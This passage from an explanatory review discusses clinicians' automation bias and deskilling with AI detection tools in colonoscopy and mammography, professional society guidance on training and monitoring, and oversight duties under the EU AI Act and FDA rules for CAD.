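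If endoscopists choose when to turn the AI off, they may do so for easy patients or on rushed days. A fixed or random schedule of AI-off cases prevents this. Hospitals should also record withdrawal times, which the Polish study lacked.

### Professional guidance

A position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, recommends that endoscopists first become competent in standard procedures and learn the principles of AI, then learn to recognise cognitive biases and avoid over-reliance. It also recommends that departments keep monitoring their main performance indicators. The statement is based on a formal expert consensus process. Levartovsky and Kopylov noted in their letter that societies were writing such guidance based on little evidence.

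The advice to establish basic competence before using AI fits the theory that people who learn with AI may never learn to work without it. The Kraków study suggests the opposite, but it had only three doctors in each group, so it is weak evidence for giving beginners AI from the start. Staged introduction remains a precaution until a randomised trial tests it.

Staged introduction may also deprive trainees' patients of the benefit of CADe, unless a supervisor watches the screen and points out what the trainee misses. In the trials that Altal and colleagues pooled, less experienced endoscopists had an ADR about seven percentage points higher with CADe. Departments also have to decide when a trainee is ready to use it. After 100 unaided colonoscopies, a measured ADR of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 44%, so departments would need to assess technique directly as well.

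The editorial on the Japanese study recommends structured feedback for endoscopists with low detection rates. This is reasonable, but the study did not test feedback.

The colonoscopy guidelines that Lux and colleagues cite differ on whether to use CADe. The main dispute is whether finding more small adenomas prevents enough cancer to justify the additional procedures and follow-up.

Conti and colleagues report a lack of specific guidelines for using AI tools in everyday breast screening. European guidelines recommend double reading, but workflows such as MASAI's replace it with single reading for most women. Conti and colleagues recommend training, standard reading procedures and explainable AI. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the mammography experiments by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference.

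In the statement from five radiology societies, Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to test a tool on their own patients before adopting it, teach users its limits and then monitor its accuracy for any decline. Monitoring the tool would not reveal a decline in a radiologist's own performance, so hospitals would also need to audit radiologists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues call for reader experiments before clinics introduce AI whose results radiologists see while deciding, because its effect may depend on the reader and on how the results are presented.

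### Legal duties

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* explains that the European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

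These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but does not require proof that clinicians make fewer errors. In the experiments described above, neither a video about the weaknesses of AI nor a mild warning about CAD made a detectable difference. A manufacturer might therefore meet the requirement with warnings and training that do little for patients. Article 14 also does not mention deskilling. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require testing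 how well they perform without AI.

It is also unclear who is responsible when a clinician and an AI system make a mistake together. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that the Act leaves this question open and that professional norms have not settled. *The Legal and Ethical Framework for AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025), from the World Endoscopy Organization, addresses medicolegal responsibility, data protection and fairness. Fourteen experts from 11 countries agreed on its recommendations in two rounds of consultation.

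In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further with the older CAD and prescribed how radiologists should use it. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA set the rules mentioned earlier, that radiologists should read without CAD first and keep findings it had not marked. In 2022, Kunar still described the unaided first reading as an FDA requirement, but this requirement does not cover every newer product, because the FDA has also cleared mammography software that radiologists can consult during their first reading. The same rule would be impractical in colonoscopy because CADe draws its boxes on live video, so an endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice to finish an unaided search first.
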